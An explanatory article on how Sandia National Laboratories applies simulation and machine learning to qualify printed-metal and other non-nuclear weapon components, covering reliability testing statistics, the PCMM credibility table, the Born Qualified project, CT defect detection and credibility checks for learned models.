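# Machine learning in the design and qualification of nuclear weapon components at Sandia National Laboratories

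## How a weapon component is qualified

Sandia National Laboratories engineers the non-nuclear components of US nuclear weapons, which contain no nuclear material or main explosive. They include electronics, batteries, housings and ceramics. Many of them spend years in storage, and engineers need good evidence long beforehand that they will work. Since about 2016 Sandia has tried to design, print, inspect and qualify parts faster with machine learning, in which software fits its behaviour to data instead of following rules a programmer wrote. How much time this can save depends on what evidence engineers already have to collect, and why.

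### Who does what

The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), part of the US Department of Energy, is responsible for the country's nuclear weapons and oversees the contractors who build them. According to NNSA's page on the operating contract, *Sandia National Laboratories*, Sandia develops, tests and produces specialized non-nuclear components and handles quality assurance and systems engineering for every US nuclear weapon.

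Sandia makes only some of the parts. Most come from the Kansas City National Security Campus, an NNSA plant in Missouri. In May 2026 NNSA said the plant supplied more than 80 percent of non-nuclear components. The plant's *Nuclear Weapon Programs* gives the same figure for everything it develops, makes, buys and delivers, so outside suppliers make some of those components. A design therefore usually has to work after it is handed from one site to another. NNSA's *Weapon Quality Policy* (2001), last amended in February 2024, sets common quality requirements for the sites at every phase of a weapon's life.

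### Qualification and acceptance

Qualification is the evidence that a design and its production process meet their requirements. Acceptance is the decision to use a particular part or production lot. A qualified process can still produce a bad part, and perfect measurements on a part do not show that its process is qualified.

Federal staff who oversee weapon quality learn these as separate jobs under the Department of Energy's *Weapon Quality Assurance Professional Program-Specific Qualification Standard* (2021). To qualify a product or a process, engineers plan, carry out and document an engineering evaluation. They record the result in a qualification evaluation release, whose status can be acceptable, conditional or expired.

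Acceptance starts with the contractor, who tests, inspects and certifies the finished product. NNSA inspectors then check it themselves, using a list of items that need inspection and a sampling plan that sets how many to examine, and they stamp the product if it passes. NNSA can delegate this inspecting and stamping to the contractor. A defect leads to a report, a search for the root cause and a corrective action. Because measurements contain error, inspectors want instruments several times more accurate than the tolerance they check (the standard's example is four to one). They may also tighten the pass limits to allow for the error, a practice called guard-banding.

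Sandia National Laboratories' *2026 labs accomplishments* (2026) lists the steps for a whole system, the B61-13, which is the newest weapon in the US stockpile. They include a final design review, qualification evaluation releases, a first production unit, flight and ground tests, and a design review and acceptance group. Sandia credits a new approach to system qualification with completing the weapon a year early, which suggests how much of a schedule qualification can take up.

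Inspectors can accept parts in two ways. They can test a sample from a lot and infer the condition of the rest, which works only to the extent that the parts are alike. Or they can judge each part on its own measurements, which they already do when a nondestructive test can measure the property that matters. Strack (2017), in *A Perspective on the Future of Engineering Design through Computation*, argued for using the second approach much more widely. Sandia would scan every serial-numbered unit with X-ray computed tomography, turn the scan into a simulation of that unit (a "digital twin"), and accept or reject the unit based on its predicted performance. In a demonstration on commercial shaped charges, these simulations distinguished good units from bad ones. Each simulation used 129,600 processor-hours, or about fifteen years of one processor's time, and Strack said that the steps from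 scan to model were not a solved problem.

### Why data are scarce

The simplest way to show that a part is reliable is to test many copies and see none fail. Suppose the tests are independent and each part works with probability R. The chance that n parts in a row all pass is then Rⁿ. To claim a reliability of at least R with confidence C, engineers need a run of passes so long that a less reliable part would rarely produce it, which means Rⁿ ≤ 1 − C. Taking logarithms gives the number of tests, rounded up:

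n = ln(1 − C) / ln(R)

At 95 percent confidence, a claim of 90 percent reliability requires 29 passed tests with no failures. A claim of 99 percent requires 299, and 99.9 percent requires 2,995, so each additional nine takes about ten times as many tests. If one test fails, the 99 percent claim requires 473 tests instead of 299. An engineer who tests thirty parts and sees all thirty pass can claim a reliability of only about 90.5 percent.

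*Scientific ML for National Security* (Oldfield, 2023) describes weapon programmes as typically having small quantities of unique parts, with expensive builds and experiments. Production capacity is also limited. Sandia said in a 2025 release, *Sandia's unique role in nuclear deterrence*, that it "cannot demand excessively large quantities of development hardware" from Kansas City, which was already delivering at its maximum rate.

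Some tests destroy the part, so a plant that needs 299 passes from such a test must build 299 parts that will never enter a weapon. If a single lot of 100 parts contains one bad part, inspectors must test 95 of them to have a 95 percent chance of finding it, and a destructive test would leave only five parts to use.

The formula also assumes that the parts tested come from the same process as the parts in service, and that the test reproduces the conditions of use. Strack noted that some tests cannot be performed at all. Counting passes wastes information, because it ignores the margin by which each part passed and what physics predicts about the next one. Simulation adds that information. Strack wanted it to reduce the reliance on testing, but added that experiments remain necessary for discovery and for checking the models.

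### Checking a simulation

Take a metal bracket with one end in a clamp and a circuit board hanging from the other. For length L, width b, thickness t, load F and a metal of stiffness E, textbook theory gives the sag at the free end as

δ = 4FL³ / (Ebt³)

Suppose the requirement allows a sag of 1.00 mm, and a computer model that divides the bracket into small elements predicts 0.80 mm.

*Verification* checks that the computer solves the model's equations correctly, and it requires no hardware. An analyst can run the code on a plain rectangular bracket and compare the answer with the formula. No formula exists for the real bracket, which has holes and rounded corners, so the analyst makes the elements smaller and checks whether the answer settles. If the answer changes from 0.80 to 0.90 mm, the first figure was partly a result of the element size.

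*Validation* checks against measurements that the model describes reality well enough for its purpose. For example, a model might predict that a bracket sags by 0.80 mm, and give the same answer as the grid is refined, while real brackets under the same load sag by 0.88 mm. The difference may arise because the model holds the end perfectly rigid while a real clamp gives a little, an error that refining the grid would not reveal.

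*Uncertainty quantification* estimates how far a prediction may be wrong and why. Sag is inversely proportional to the cube of thickness, so a bracket that is 2 percent too thin sags about 6 percent more, or 0.93 mm instead of 0.88. That leaves about a third of the 0.20 mm margin the first simulation predicted. Thickness varies from one bracket to the next, and engineers call this aleatory uncertainty because a better understanding of the problem does not reduce it. The stiffness of a given clamp has one true value that nobody has measured yet, so the uncertainty about it is epistemic and can be reduced by another experiment.

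### The Predictive Capability Maturity Model

Analysts sometimes defend their simulations on other grounds. Eckert, Mullins and colleagues (2019) from Sandia opened a course at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory with some examples, including that the analyst has fifty years of experience, that the computer is the biggest available, and that the deliverable is due today.

Sandia's remedy dates from 2007. Oberkampf, Pilch and Trucano (2007), in *Predictive Capability Maturity Model for Computational Modeling and Simulation*, proposed a table, the PCMM, for grading the evidence behind a simulation. It has six elements and four levels. Each level includes the demands of the levels below it. In shortened form:

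| Element | Level 0: scoping studies | Level 1: design support | Level 2: qualification support | Level 3: qualification or certification based on the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Representation and geometric fidelity | Judgment only | Major components, much simplified | Major and some minor components, little simplified | Everything as built, including gaps and fasteners |
| Physics and material model fidelity | Unknown or purely empirical models | Some physics, calibrated on related systems | Physics for all important processes, much calibration | Physics throughout, little calibration |
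| Code verification | Minimal testing | Managed software, routine tests, some benchmarks | Convergence measured for some algorithms | Convergence measured for all important algorithms |
| Solution verification | Numerical error unknown or large | Rough estimate of numerical error | Error shown to be small for some outputs | Error small for all important outputs, key runs reproduced independently |
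| Model validation | Few or no comparisons with tests | Comparisons of limited relevance, or poorly known test error | Measured accuracy for some key outputs | Measured accuracy for all important outputs, in relevant conditions |
| Uncertainty quantification and sensitivity analysis | Uncertainty ignored | Uncertainty carried through the model, kinds mixed | Aleatory and epistemic kinds kept apart | Full treatment, including doubt about the model itself |

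Level 2 also calls for some peer review and level 3 for independent review. (The 2007 report is inconsistent about level 2: the reviewers are external in its summary and internal in its main text.)

The column headings give the main rule: more evidence is needed as the consequences of an error grow and as the decision relies more on the model. Level 0 can be adequate for a first sketch of the bracket. Level 2 suits a high-consequence part when both simulation and tests support its qualification. Level 3 applies when the qualification relies mainly on simulation rather than on tests of the complete system.

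A second rule limits the scores for validation and uncertainty quantification to two levels above the weaker of the two verification elements. A simulation with no verification therefore cannot score above level 2 for validation, however many tests it matches. Without verification, a simulation may agree with a test only because a numerical error happens to cancel an error in the physical model.

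Oberkampf and colleagues cautioned that a higher grade does not imply a more accurate prediction, since better uncertainty analysis may only reveal how poor the prediction always was. They also used "validation" more narrowly than many engineers do, to mean measuring the disagreement between model and experiment. Whether that disagreement is tolerable is a separate decision for the project, so an assessor assigns the grades first and compares them with the project's needs afterwards. In their worked example, the six grades, in the order of the table, were 1, 2, 1, 0, 1, 0 against requirements of 2, 2, 1, 2, 2, 3. Two elements met their requirements, and uncertainty quantification fell short by three levels.

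They advised against averaging the grades, which they compared to judging a chain by the average strength of its links. They suggested always reporting the minimum and maximum beside the average, since managers want a single number anyway. Eckert and colleagues went further. They used the PCMM to guide a discussion, about an hour per element, in which analysts and experimenters work out what evidence is missing, and they said it is not a score.

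Sandia has revised the table several times. Hills, Witkowski and colleagues wrote in *Development of a fourth generation predictive capability maturity model* that the laboratory used it mainly for physics-based simulation for nuclear weapons. That emphasis makes it poorly suited to machine learning. Under the 2007 definitions, a model based entirely on statistical fits to data gets level 0 for physics, and most learned models are of this kind. Sandia began adapting the PCMM to learned models in the 2020s.

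### Printed metal, digital engineering and surrogate models

Additive manufacturing, or 3D printing, builds a part layer by layer from a digital model. In one common process for metal, a laser melts a pattern into a thin layer of powder, the machine spreads fresh powder on top, and the cycle repeats, often thousands of times. Designers can make shapes that cutting tools cannot produce, and can change a design without new tooling.

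Printed metal parts are hard to qualify because the printer makes the material and the part at the same time. A conventional shop cuts a bracket from a metal bar whose strength the supplier has already measured. In a printer, each spot melts, solidifies within a fraction of a second and heats up again as the machine adds later layers. The cooling rate affects the metal's internal grains and therefore its strength. Too little heat leaves gaps between layers, and too much can trap bubbles. Cooling depends on the shape of the part and its place in the machine, and the powder, gas flow and laser all change over time. Two builds from the same file can therefore differ in strength, and a test piece from one corner of a build may be a poor guide to the strength of a thin wall in another.

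Tests are scarce, and qualifying a material by testing alone requires many of them. NIST's *Qualification for Additive Manufacturing Materials, Processes, and Parts*, a project page that the US standards institute created in 2014, estimates that full qualification takes many thousands of tests, millions of dollars and 5 to 15 years. A minor change to the process means starting again. NIST describes two cheaper routes. Engineers can show with moderate testing that a new process is equivalent to a qualified one, or they can demonstrate performance in a computer model and confirm it with a few tests. The model-based route requires the least testing but carries the most uncertainty. Sandia's Born Qualified project set out to combine this route with measurements taken during printing.

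Modelling and measurement both depend on good records. Digital engineering keeps requirements, designs, simulations and test data in linked digital models throughout a product's life. If someone changes the thickness of the bracket, engineers can see from the links which simulations no longer apply. Each measurement also stays attached to the serial number of the part it came from. These records can help analysts find causes of variation that they could not find from the nominal design alone. Strack reported that when simulations used the exact parts and lot numbers, differences between individual electrical components tended to be the main source of variation in flight-test measurements.

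Speed is the remaining obstacle, since uncertainty quantification may require thousands of runs of a simulation that takes days. A surrogate model is a fast approximation of a slow simulation. It may be a neural network or something as simple as a curve through twenty simulation results. In an example Oldfield gave from physics simulation, a neural network replaced computationally intensive atomic-physics calculations in a design search over more than thirty parameters. It ran about ten times faster with high accuracy.

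"High accuracy" here means agreement with the calculations the network replaced. A surrogate for the bracket could match the original simulation to within a hundredth of a millimetre and still be wrong about the clamp, because it was trained on a simulation that holds the end rigid. The surrogate also adds its own error, which may grow quickly outside the range of its training examples. For example, a curve fitted to brackets between 2 and 3 mm thick gives an answer for a 1 mm bracket, but the fitted data provide no evidence that the answer is right.

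## Predicting and scanning printed parts, 2016 to 2020

Sandia's first large attempt to qualify printed parts faster was Born Qualified, a research project that ran from fiscal year 2016 to fiscal year 2018, cost about $13 million and involved more than 70 staff, postdocs and students. According to *Born Qualified Grand Challenge LDRD Final Report* (Roach, Abdeljawad and colleagues, 2018), the aim was to predict a part's performance, with margins and uncertainties, from simulations and measurements of its printing. Engineers would then test finished parts mainly to confirm the prediction. *Changing the Engineering Design & Qualification Paradigm in Component Design & Manufacturing* (Roach, 2017) presented the project as a three-year step in a 15-year vision.

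### From process to performance

The prediction follows a chain from process through structure and properties to performance.

*Process* covers the laser's power, speed and path, and the powder it melts. A simulation uses these to compute how hot each point gets and how quickly it cools. *Structure* means the metal's grains and pores. Sandia passed the temperature history to a second simulation, which grows grains on a three-dimensional grid through many small random changes. *Properties* include stiffness, yield strength (the stress at which the metal starts to deform permanently) and ductility (how far it stretches before it breaks). *Performance* is whether the finished part does its job. A model of the whole part computes this from the part's properties, pores and residual stress (stress that uneven cooling leaves inside the metal).

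Errors accumulate along the chain. Suppose a small error in the predicted structure changes the predicted properties *a* times as much, and an error in the properties changes the predicted performance *b* times as much. If the models for structure, properties and performance make independent errors of typical size s₁, s₂ and s₃, the typical error s of the final prediction is given by

s² = s₃² + (b·s₂)² + (a·b·s₁)²

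An accurate model of the finished part therefore cannot make up for a poor model of its grains, unless performance hardly depends on them.

Sandia planned to check the start of the chain with measurements during printing, but infrared cameras could misread temperature by hundreds of degrees, because the radiation from a hot surface depends on its roughness, oxidation and composition as well as its temperature. The team built an instrument that picks up microwaves at 137 GHz and measures this surface effect directly. Roach expected the instrument to be accurate to about 10°C. At the end of the project, it still needed faster readings and finer spatial resolution.

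### Alinstante and the tensile tests

The rest of the chain required tests of many printed samples. Roach listed the usual steps as two weeks of chemical analysis, six of preparing samples for the microscope, four of X-ray analysis, six of machining test pieces, six of testing and four of data analysis. Done in sequence, they take 28 weeks. Sandia wanted results within hours, so it developed a robotic test cell called Alinstante to handle samples and run automated instruments. Its 3D scanner could record up to a million points on a part's surface in about three minutes. The team also built a tensile tester that could run up to 50 tests automatically.

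Testing many bars revealed problems that testing a few would have missed. The team pulled 1,065 small bars from nine builds until they broke. In the sixth build, 25 bars broke at strains below 1.95 percent, while every bar in the other eight builds stretched further. A full build had 120 bars, so about one in five from the sixth build was unusually brittle. The other eight builds supplied at least 945 bars, and by the formula for tests without a failure, 945 passes would support a claim that 99.7 percent of bars stretch beyond 1.95 percent. That claim would have been badly wrong for the sixth build, because bars printed together share the same problems and are not independent tests.

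The measurements were also inconsistent. In a set of 120 bars, yield strength correlated strongly with stiffness (0.76) but hardly at all with density (−0.04). Roach had expected to find more strong correlations. The team measured stiffness twice, once as the load increased and once as it decreased, and the two results had a correlation of only 0.21. True stiffness varies little within one steel, so much of the scatter in these results may have been measurement error.

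An external advisory board, with members from industry, universities, the Kansas City plant and other laboratories, raised the same concern. Its four reports are appendices to the final report by Roach and colleagues. In July 2017 the board said that the test data did not match the sophistication of the method, and advised the team to show consistent stiffness before trying to explain strength. It also doubted that the robot was necessary, because a single automated line may not suit both short and long tests. By April 2018 the board was more positive, and knew of no other group with a comparable ability to produce large amounts of high-quality data.

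### What the project could predict

Sandia had no way to simulate residual stress in printed parts before Born Qualified. The team's first models simulated every pass of the laser, and some simulations took weeks. The team then developed a simplified model that took 24 minutes to simulate the printing of a valve housing just over 1.3 inches (33 mm) tall. The printer builds the housing in more than 1,100 layers, which takes over six hours. Los Alamos National Laboratory measured the stress in a real housing with neutrons, which reveal how far the atoms inside the metal have moved apart or together. The model's predictions agreed well with these measurements.

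This was the project's most convincing result because the team compared a prediction with an independent measurement of an actual part. The model is also fast enough for engineers to try many printing settings before they use the printer. However, the comparison covers one part and one quantity, residual stress, which is only one of the inputs to performance.

The team also measured 15 properties of each test bar made of 17-4PH stainless steel and used cluster analysis, which groups similar items, to sort the bars into four clusters. Properties varied with position on the build plate. In another steel, tests of about 30 bars in each of three orientations showed that printing direction strongly affects yield strength.

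Little of this was machine learning. The residual-stress model solves equations for heat and force. The correlations and regressions are ordinary statistics, in which an analyst chooses a simple formula and the computer fits its coefficients. Cluster analysis comes closest, since the algorithm finds the groups itself, but it does not predict the strength of the next bar. Roach's 2017 list of data science techniques included surrogate models, design of experiments and optimization, but did not mention machine learning by name. In October 2016 the advisory board had described data science as an "island" within the project. Its report ended by suggesting that machine learning might be worth considering, given the plan's 15-year length.

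### Where the chain broke

One early failure involved simulations of the shape of the track that a laser melts in metal. The predictions matched experiments to within the calculated uncertainty on bare plates, but not on plates with powder. Roach and colleagues attributed the mismatch to uncertainties the model left out, the difficulty of modelling powder and problems with the experimental data. They also said the comparison gave them confidence in other predicted trends, such as melt temperature and depth. This is hard to accept without more measurements, since track shape was the quantity they had checked and the predictions for powder were wrong.

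The link between structure and properties was inconsistent. In 17-4PH steel, the team fitted regressions that related yield strength to the number, size and spacing of voids. In another stainless steel, 316L, neither the number of voids nor their average volume showed a trend with strength or ductility, although few scans were available. Averages may also omit important differences between samples. When the team scanned samples at high resolution during tests, it found that groups of neighbouring voids drove the fracture. A machine learning model given only the number and average size of voids could not distinguish a bar with clustered voids from one whose voids are spread out, if both had the same values.

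The largest problem was missing records. The most detailed structural data came from CT scans of 100 bars that had no process records. Many other bars had process records and measured properties but no scans. Most analyses could therefore connect only two or three of the chain's four stages. The advisory board had identified data management as a risk at its first meeting, in March 2016, and recommended adding a data scientist. In July 2017 the board praised the models but wrote that Sandia "lacks the high quality, reproducible data" to validate them. New printers of a type used at other NNSA sites began operating too late to supply comparable data.

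With five months left, the board advised the team to spend 60 percent of its remaining effort on publishing and 40 percent on validating the models. It admired the linked simulations but noted that only limited data had passed between them. Roach and colleagues reported that the project met all its milestones but named no component that had qualified this way. The board had already questioned the project's name, fearing it might do more harm than good among weapon engineers who thought the idea virtually impossible. It considered future performance the hardest issue in qualification, including how to be sure that a part will work in 30 years.

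### Scanning finished parts

Sandia could avoid the first half of the chain by scanning the finished part for pores instead of predicting them. By 2019 it also had the computing power to try this with machine learning. Smith (2019), in *Machine Learning (ML) Infrastructure and Applied Research for Nuclear Deterrence*, counted 412 users and 78 projects on one of the laboratory's shared systems. One line of work took up Strack's proposal to accept each part individually, using a CT scan and a simulation. Between these two steps, machine learning would label the materials and defects in the scan. Smith called this qualification, although it is a form of acceptance.

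A CT scan is a three-dimensional grid of small cubes called voxels. The brightness of each voxel depends on how strongly the material there absorbs X-rays. Noise blurs the boundaries between materials, so brightness alone doesn't reliably show which voxels are metal and which are void. To label each voxel, Sandia adapted V-Net, a neural network that Milletari and colleagues designed in 2016 for medical scans. The first half of V-Net filters and shrinks the scan in stages, so later layers take in larger regions. The second half expands the result to the original grid, and direct connections between the halves restore fine detail. The output is a probability for each label at every voxel. The network learns from scans that people have labelled.

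Defects are rare, which makes training difficult. Suppose one voxel in 1,000 belongs to a void. A network that labels everything as solid is right 99.9 percent of the time and finds no voids at all. Sandia showed the network rare examples more often and increased the penalty for getting them wrong. If the network gives the correct label a probability p, the penalty for that voxel is

penalty = −w · ln(p)

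where w is larger for rarer labels. In this example, a weight of 999 for voids and 1 for solid metal gives the two labels equal total weight. If the network assigns a real void a probability of only 1 percent, the penalty rises from 4.6 to about 4,600.

The method had also been limited to scans of 64 × 64 × 128 voxels, or about 524,000, while each scanner produced 2 terabytes of data a week. Sandia extended it to the scanner's full resolution of 2000 × 2000 × 2000 voxels, or 8 billion, about 15,000 times as many. Shrinking a full scan to the old size would merge about 31 voxels into one along its width, and a pore ten voxels wide would mostly disappear.

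V-Net can only learn defects that people have labelled, and some are too rare for that. For these Sandia tried AnoGAN, which Schlegl and colleagues developed in 2017 for scans of the retina. It trains two networks on normal scans. A generator turns a list of random numbers, z, into an image G(z), while a second network tries to tell generated images from real ones. The generator improves until its images look normal. Given a new scan x, the software searches for the z that produces the closest match, and then computes the difference at each point:

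difference = |x − G(z)|

The difference is large wherever the scan contains something the generator cannot reproduce. In Smith's examples, it highlighted voids and unusual particles. But a feature that produces a large difference may be harmless, and a generator that reproduces fine texture poorly will also cause false alarms in good parts. If the training scans contain small pores, the generator may learn to reproduce them, and the method will then miss them.

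Smith reported that V-Net found gross defects and that Sandia was moving it into production. Fine defects and CT image quality remained research problems. The presentation gave neither recall (the share of real defects found) nor a false alarm rate for either method, so it offers little evidence about whether they were good enough to accept parts. Missing a fine defect would also affect the simulation that follows. If the software labels a pore as solid metal, the simulation will predict the performance of a sounder part than the real one.

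### Printed metal after Born Qualified

Some later work at Sandia aimed at simpler checks. Kramer, LeBrun and Pegues (2022) warned in *Scientific Foundations and Approaches for Qualification of Additively Manufactured Structural Components* that a test piece printed beside a part may not represent it. For example, Born Qualified had shown that thin struts could have as little as 40 percent of the strength of bulk material, partly because of their size and the direction of printing.

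Kramer and colleagues proposed printing a small test piece with each build and twisting it as soon as the build ends. When they reduced the laser's energy, the results quickly fell more than three standard deviations below normal. They illustrated the benefit of catching faults early with two machines that together make 20 parts a day at $1,000 each. A fault caught within a day costs $20,000, while one found after 42 days costs $840,000. The twist test can identify a bad build, but a pass does not show that every part is good. For qualification, the team proposed using tests and simulations to map the range of conditions in which a part performs well. They left predicting part performance for this map to future work.

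Other Sandia researchers, including Jensen and Koepke, tested more than 250 bars of 316L steel, each about 1 mm² in cross-section, to learn how printing settings affect small features. They reported the work in *Optimization of stochastic feature properties in laser powder bed fusion*.

Machine learning became central in BeyondFingerprinting, a Sandia project that ran from 2021 to 2024. Boyce (2024), who had worked on Born Qualified's tensile tests, wrote in a conference abstract that the relationship between how a part is made and its properties is often too complex for detailed simulation to predict fully. In *BeyondFingerprinting*, Boyce, Dingreville and colleagues (2024) instead trained algorithms on both experiments and simulations, and constrained them with physical laws and expert knowledge.

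One of the project's tools addresses the problem of combining different kinds of data. Trask, Martinez and colleagues (2022), in *Unsupervised physics-informed disentanglement of multimodal data for high-throughput scientific discovery*, trained a network on printed metal lattices. It converts an image of a lattice and a record of how the lattice deforms under load into positions on one shared map. Each position comes with an uncertainty. If the two estimates are m₁ and m₂, with variances v₁ and v₂, the combined position is

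m = (m₁/v₁ + m₂/v₂) / (1/v₁ + 1/v₂)

so the more certain measurement counts for more. The network can then start from the image alone and predict the mechanical response, which Trask and colleagues found it did accurately. A model of this kind can use parts with incomplete data, but it still needs some parts with both kinds of measurement to learn how they are related. Born Qualified's 100 scanned bars would have shown it nothing directly about how printing settings affect pores.

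In 2024, Sandia News reported in *Advanced Science & Technology* that Sandia had combined fast tensile tests, this type of network and a faster simulation method to speed up the development of production protocols for a printed product made of Kovar, an alloy that expands with heat about as much as some glasses do. An optimization algorithm balances several goals and suggests which settings to try next. The article gives no figure for the time saved. This is a low-risk use of machine learning because engineers can print and test the suggested settings, and a poor suggestion wastes only one build.

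Predicting a part's strength without breaking it requires more data. In *A Data-Driven Framework for Direct Local Tensile Property Prediction*, researchers at Oak Ridge National Laboratory trained models on 6,299 tensile specimens, nearly six times as many as in Born Qualified's nine builds. They matched the steel specimens to images of the powder, readings from the machine's sensors and the laser's path, so the models could learn from process and property data on the same pieces.

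Regulators have been slower to accept these methods. In March 2026 NASA and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) published a strategy for using materials simulations to qualify printed metal in aircraft. One co-author, Corbett Battaile of Sandia, had spoken at Born Qualified's first advisory board meeting. *Computational Materials for Qualification and Certification (CM4QC) Strategy Document* (Glaessgen, Gorelik and colleagues, 2026) gives its authors' own views and does not set agency policy. It reports that engineers already use such models in early development, but that regulators and manufacturers do not yet trust them for qualification. FAA rules on materials for airframes still allow only test data. The strategy would keep physical tests and use more of them to calibrate and check models. It lists predictions of bulk residual stress among the few methods ready for regular use,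 which fits Born Qualified's best result.

Glaessgen and colleagues based a scale for rating simulations, with five levels and eight criteria, on Sandia's earlier work on simulation maturity. A simulation's overall level is its lowest score on any criterion, and the same software can have different levels for different uses. They were particularly cautious about machine learning, which they said can be "wildly inaccurate" outside the range of its training data. The printer is part of that range, so data from one printer may not be enough for a model that engineers will use on another. This is a practical problem for Sandia because Kansas City usually uses its own equipment to make the components Sandia designs.

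## What evidence a learned model must supply, 2021 to 2025

Engineers build a conventional simulation from physics, then use data to set a few unknown values and check the predictions. A learned model is derived from the data, so flaws in the data can become part of the model. Engineers therefore need proof that the data are credible before they can judge the model, according to Sandia News' *Ensure machine learning results are accurate*.

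### Checking the data

An early project dealt with stockpile surveillance, in which engineers look for problems in weapons already in service. They operate hardware without destroying it and record the signals, which a learned classifier then sorts. NNSA's Advanced Simulation and Computing program paid for the work. Sandia's *Credibility in Scientific Machine Learning* (2021) describes the team's plan to find which features of a signal best separate the classes, examine the noise in the measurements, and distinguish the uncertainty in each prediction that more work could reduce from the uncertainty it could not.

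One common way to make this split is to train several classifiers on different samples of the data. If each gives a probability p that a signal is normal, the variance of the prediction is

total = average of p(1 − p) + variance of p

If every classifier gives 0.5, the first term is 0.25 and the second is zero. The signals of good and bad parts overlap, and more data of the same kind will not separate them. If half the classifiers give 0.05 and half give 0.95, the total is still 0.25, but the second term accounts for about 0.20 of it. The classifiers disagree, and more examples would probably help.

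Neither term reveals a mislabelled training set. Classifiers that learn from the same wrong labels can agree on a wrong answer, so someone still has to check where the data came from.

### Adapting the PCMM

At a conference in 2022, Erin Acquesta of Sandia presented a version of the PCMM, the laboratory's table for grading simulations, for scientific machine learning. The version in Sandia News replaces four of the six elements:

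| Original element | Adapted element | Question about the learned model |
|---|---|---|
| Representation and geometric fidelity | Data representation | Do the data represent the relevant population? |
| Physics and material model fidelity | Domain awareness | Which physical behaviour must the model preserve, and does it? |
| Code verification | Code correctness | Can the team assure the quality of the software? |
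| Solution verification | Explainability | Can the model's customers get an explanation of its results? |
| Model validation | Validation | Do predictions agree with real data kept out of the training? |
| Uncertainty quantification | Uncertainty quantification | Which uncertainties can engineers reduce, and which must they accept? |

Under the second row, a learned model of a bracket could earn credit for physics by preserving a known fact, such as that a thicker bracket sags less. The 2007 table, by contrast, gives any purely statistical model the lowest grade for physics.

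Verification was harder to adapt. Acquesta (2024) pointed out in *Evaluating a Credibility Technical Basis Towards Trusted AI for High Consequence Applications* that verification means checking whether a computer solves the equations correctly, and a learned model does not start with equations. A theorem guarantees that a large enough neural network can approximate any continuous function well, but training may still produce a poor approximation.

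Some learned models keep the equations and add a correction. If x is the state of a system and f(x) is the known physics, the model becomes

dx/dt = f(x) + N(x)

where N is a neural network that learns what f leaves out. Acquesta's example was an epidemic model with a learned correction. The correction can reduce the error in the original equations, but it brings its own uncertainties from the network's fitted values, its design and its numerical error. An analyst has to combine these with the uncertainties in f.

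Kirsch, Fathi and Rider (2024), in *Credibility Assessment of Machine Learning-based Surrogate Model Prediction on NACA 0012 Airfoil*, tried the adapted table on a public problem, the lift and drag of a standard wing section. They first checked the parent simulation on increasingly fine grids, then trained a neural network on 90 percent of its results and tested it on the rest. They repeated the training on many splits of the data. The average error was about 0.0001.

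The network was less accurate when compared with wind-tunnel measurements. Its error was moderate and closely followed that of the simulation it was trained on, so most of the error came from the simulation.

The measurements also needed checking. The wind-tunnel engineers put grit on the wing to trigger turbulence. The highest lift-to-drag ratio was 20 to 30 percent lower when they wrapped the grit around the front of the wing than when they placed it slightly further back. An analyst who pooled the two sets of measurements would be validating the model against two different experiments.

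Kirsch and colleagues wrote a datasheet recording the origin, purpose and limits of their training data, so that later users would depend less on the developer's memory. Their analysis excluded uncertainty in the inputs, and they said that the field had not yet established best practices for assessing surrogates. Their version of the table also kept both verification elements and treated explainability as part of verification, so Sandia's researchers had not settled on one form of the table.

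Joshua Kaizer of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has questioned whether learned models need a separate credibility framework. He chairs a subcommittee on AI at ASME, the American engineering society that publishes standards for checking simulations. In *Credibility Assessment Framework for Machine Learned Models, Revisited*, he proposes one framework for both learned and physics-based models. It treats a physics-based model as a data-driven model about which engineers know more than the current data show.

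Kaizer also objects that most frameworks rely on experience and expert judgment, so they may miss new kinds of error. The objection applies to Sandia's table, whose elements come from long experience with simulations. The alternative is to list what must be true of any credible model and ask whether engineers can demonstrate each point. However, Kaizer's framework is a proposal, and ASME's subcommittee only recently started writing one.

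### Documenting a surrogate in under three hours

The full process takes a lot of computing. In one uncertainty study of the B61-12 weapon system, a Los Alamos supercomputer took a week to run 120 simulations, each on 1,200 processors for several hours, according to Sandia News' *Credibility Framework for Intrinsic Credibility Evidence in Analysis Workflows*. If engineers counted those runs as physical tests and all 120 passed, the results would support a reliability of only about 97.5 percent at 95 percent confidence. Sandia has released software that helps teams plan, collect and archive the evidence.

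In *Advancing Model Credibility for Linked Multi-Physics Surrogate Models* (2022), Schunk, McMurray and Gonzales reported that the credibility process often needed a specialist in verification, validation and uncertainty quantification, and that limited funding and staff slowed it down. They designed a procedure that a modeller can finish in under two to three hours, with a specialist only as a consultant.

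The procedure is for SOLSTICE, a Sandia method for linking fast models of different physics, such as airflow and vibration, on a desktop computer. These models don't have to be machine-learned. The pilot project used a simpler structural model, with mass and stiffness values taken from slower codes.

A script first produces a draft document in less than two minutes. The modeller adds the model's purpose, equations and assumptions, and any uncertainty inherited from a slower simulation. Next comes a sensitivity analysis, in which the software varies the inputs at random and ranks them by their effect on the output. The script also runs the model with different time steps. Schunk and colleagues gave these sample results:

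| Time step | Run time (seconds) | Error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.000001 s (baseline) | 57.23 | – |
| 1 s | 0.48 | 3.68 × 10⁴⁴ |
| 0.1 s | 0.59 | 2.24 × 10³⁶ |
| 0.01 s | 0.63 | 0.0137 |
| 0.001 s | 0.71 | 0.000432 |
| Variable, at most 1 s | 0.60 | 0.00898 |

Errors as large as 10⁴⁴ are typical of numerical instability. Suppose a quantity x decays at a rate of 100 per second. With a time step of h seconds, a simple solver computes each new value as

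new x = (1 − 100h) · x

When h is 0.001, each step multiplies x by 0.9, so x shrinks as it should. When h is 1, each step multiplies x by −99, and after 22 steps its magnitude has grown by a factor of nearly 10⁴⁴.

In the sample, the 1-second step ran less than a quarter of a second faster than the 0.001-second step and gave a useless answer. The 0.001-second step was still about 80 times faster than the baseline. The table gives no error for the baseline, so the other errors apparently measure the difference from that run. This comparison checks the numerical solution and would not detect a wrong assumption about airflow. The script can also compare the model with test data, but Schunk and colleagues said that such data often do not exist.

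The procedure was intended for early design, as a supplement to the full process. Sandia was piloting it on aerodynamics, structural dynamics and thermal batteries. It saves expert time, but modellers largely check their own work. The procedure does also call for peer review of the method.

### NNSA's interim rule

NNSA set a stricter condition for high-consequence decisions in *Artificial Intelligence for Nuclear Deterrence Strategy* (Ahrens, Debardeleben and colleagues, 2023), which laid out the plans of its Advanced Simulation and Computing program. Contributors came from NNSA and its three weapons laboratories, and the Department of Energy released the strategy in March 2024. The program intended to combine its existing checks on simulations with newer work on bias, interpretability and explainability. Until it resolves these issues, AI may be used in high-consequence decisions only if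 engineers restrict it to validated solutions or keep a human in the loop.

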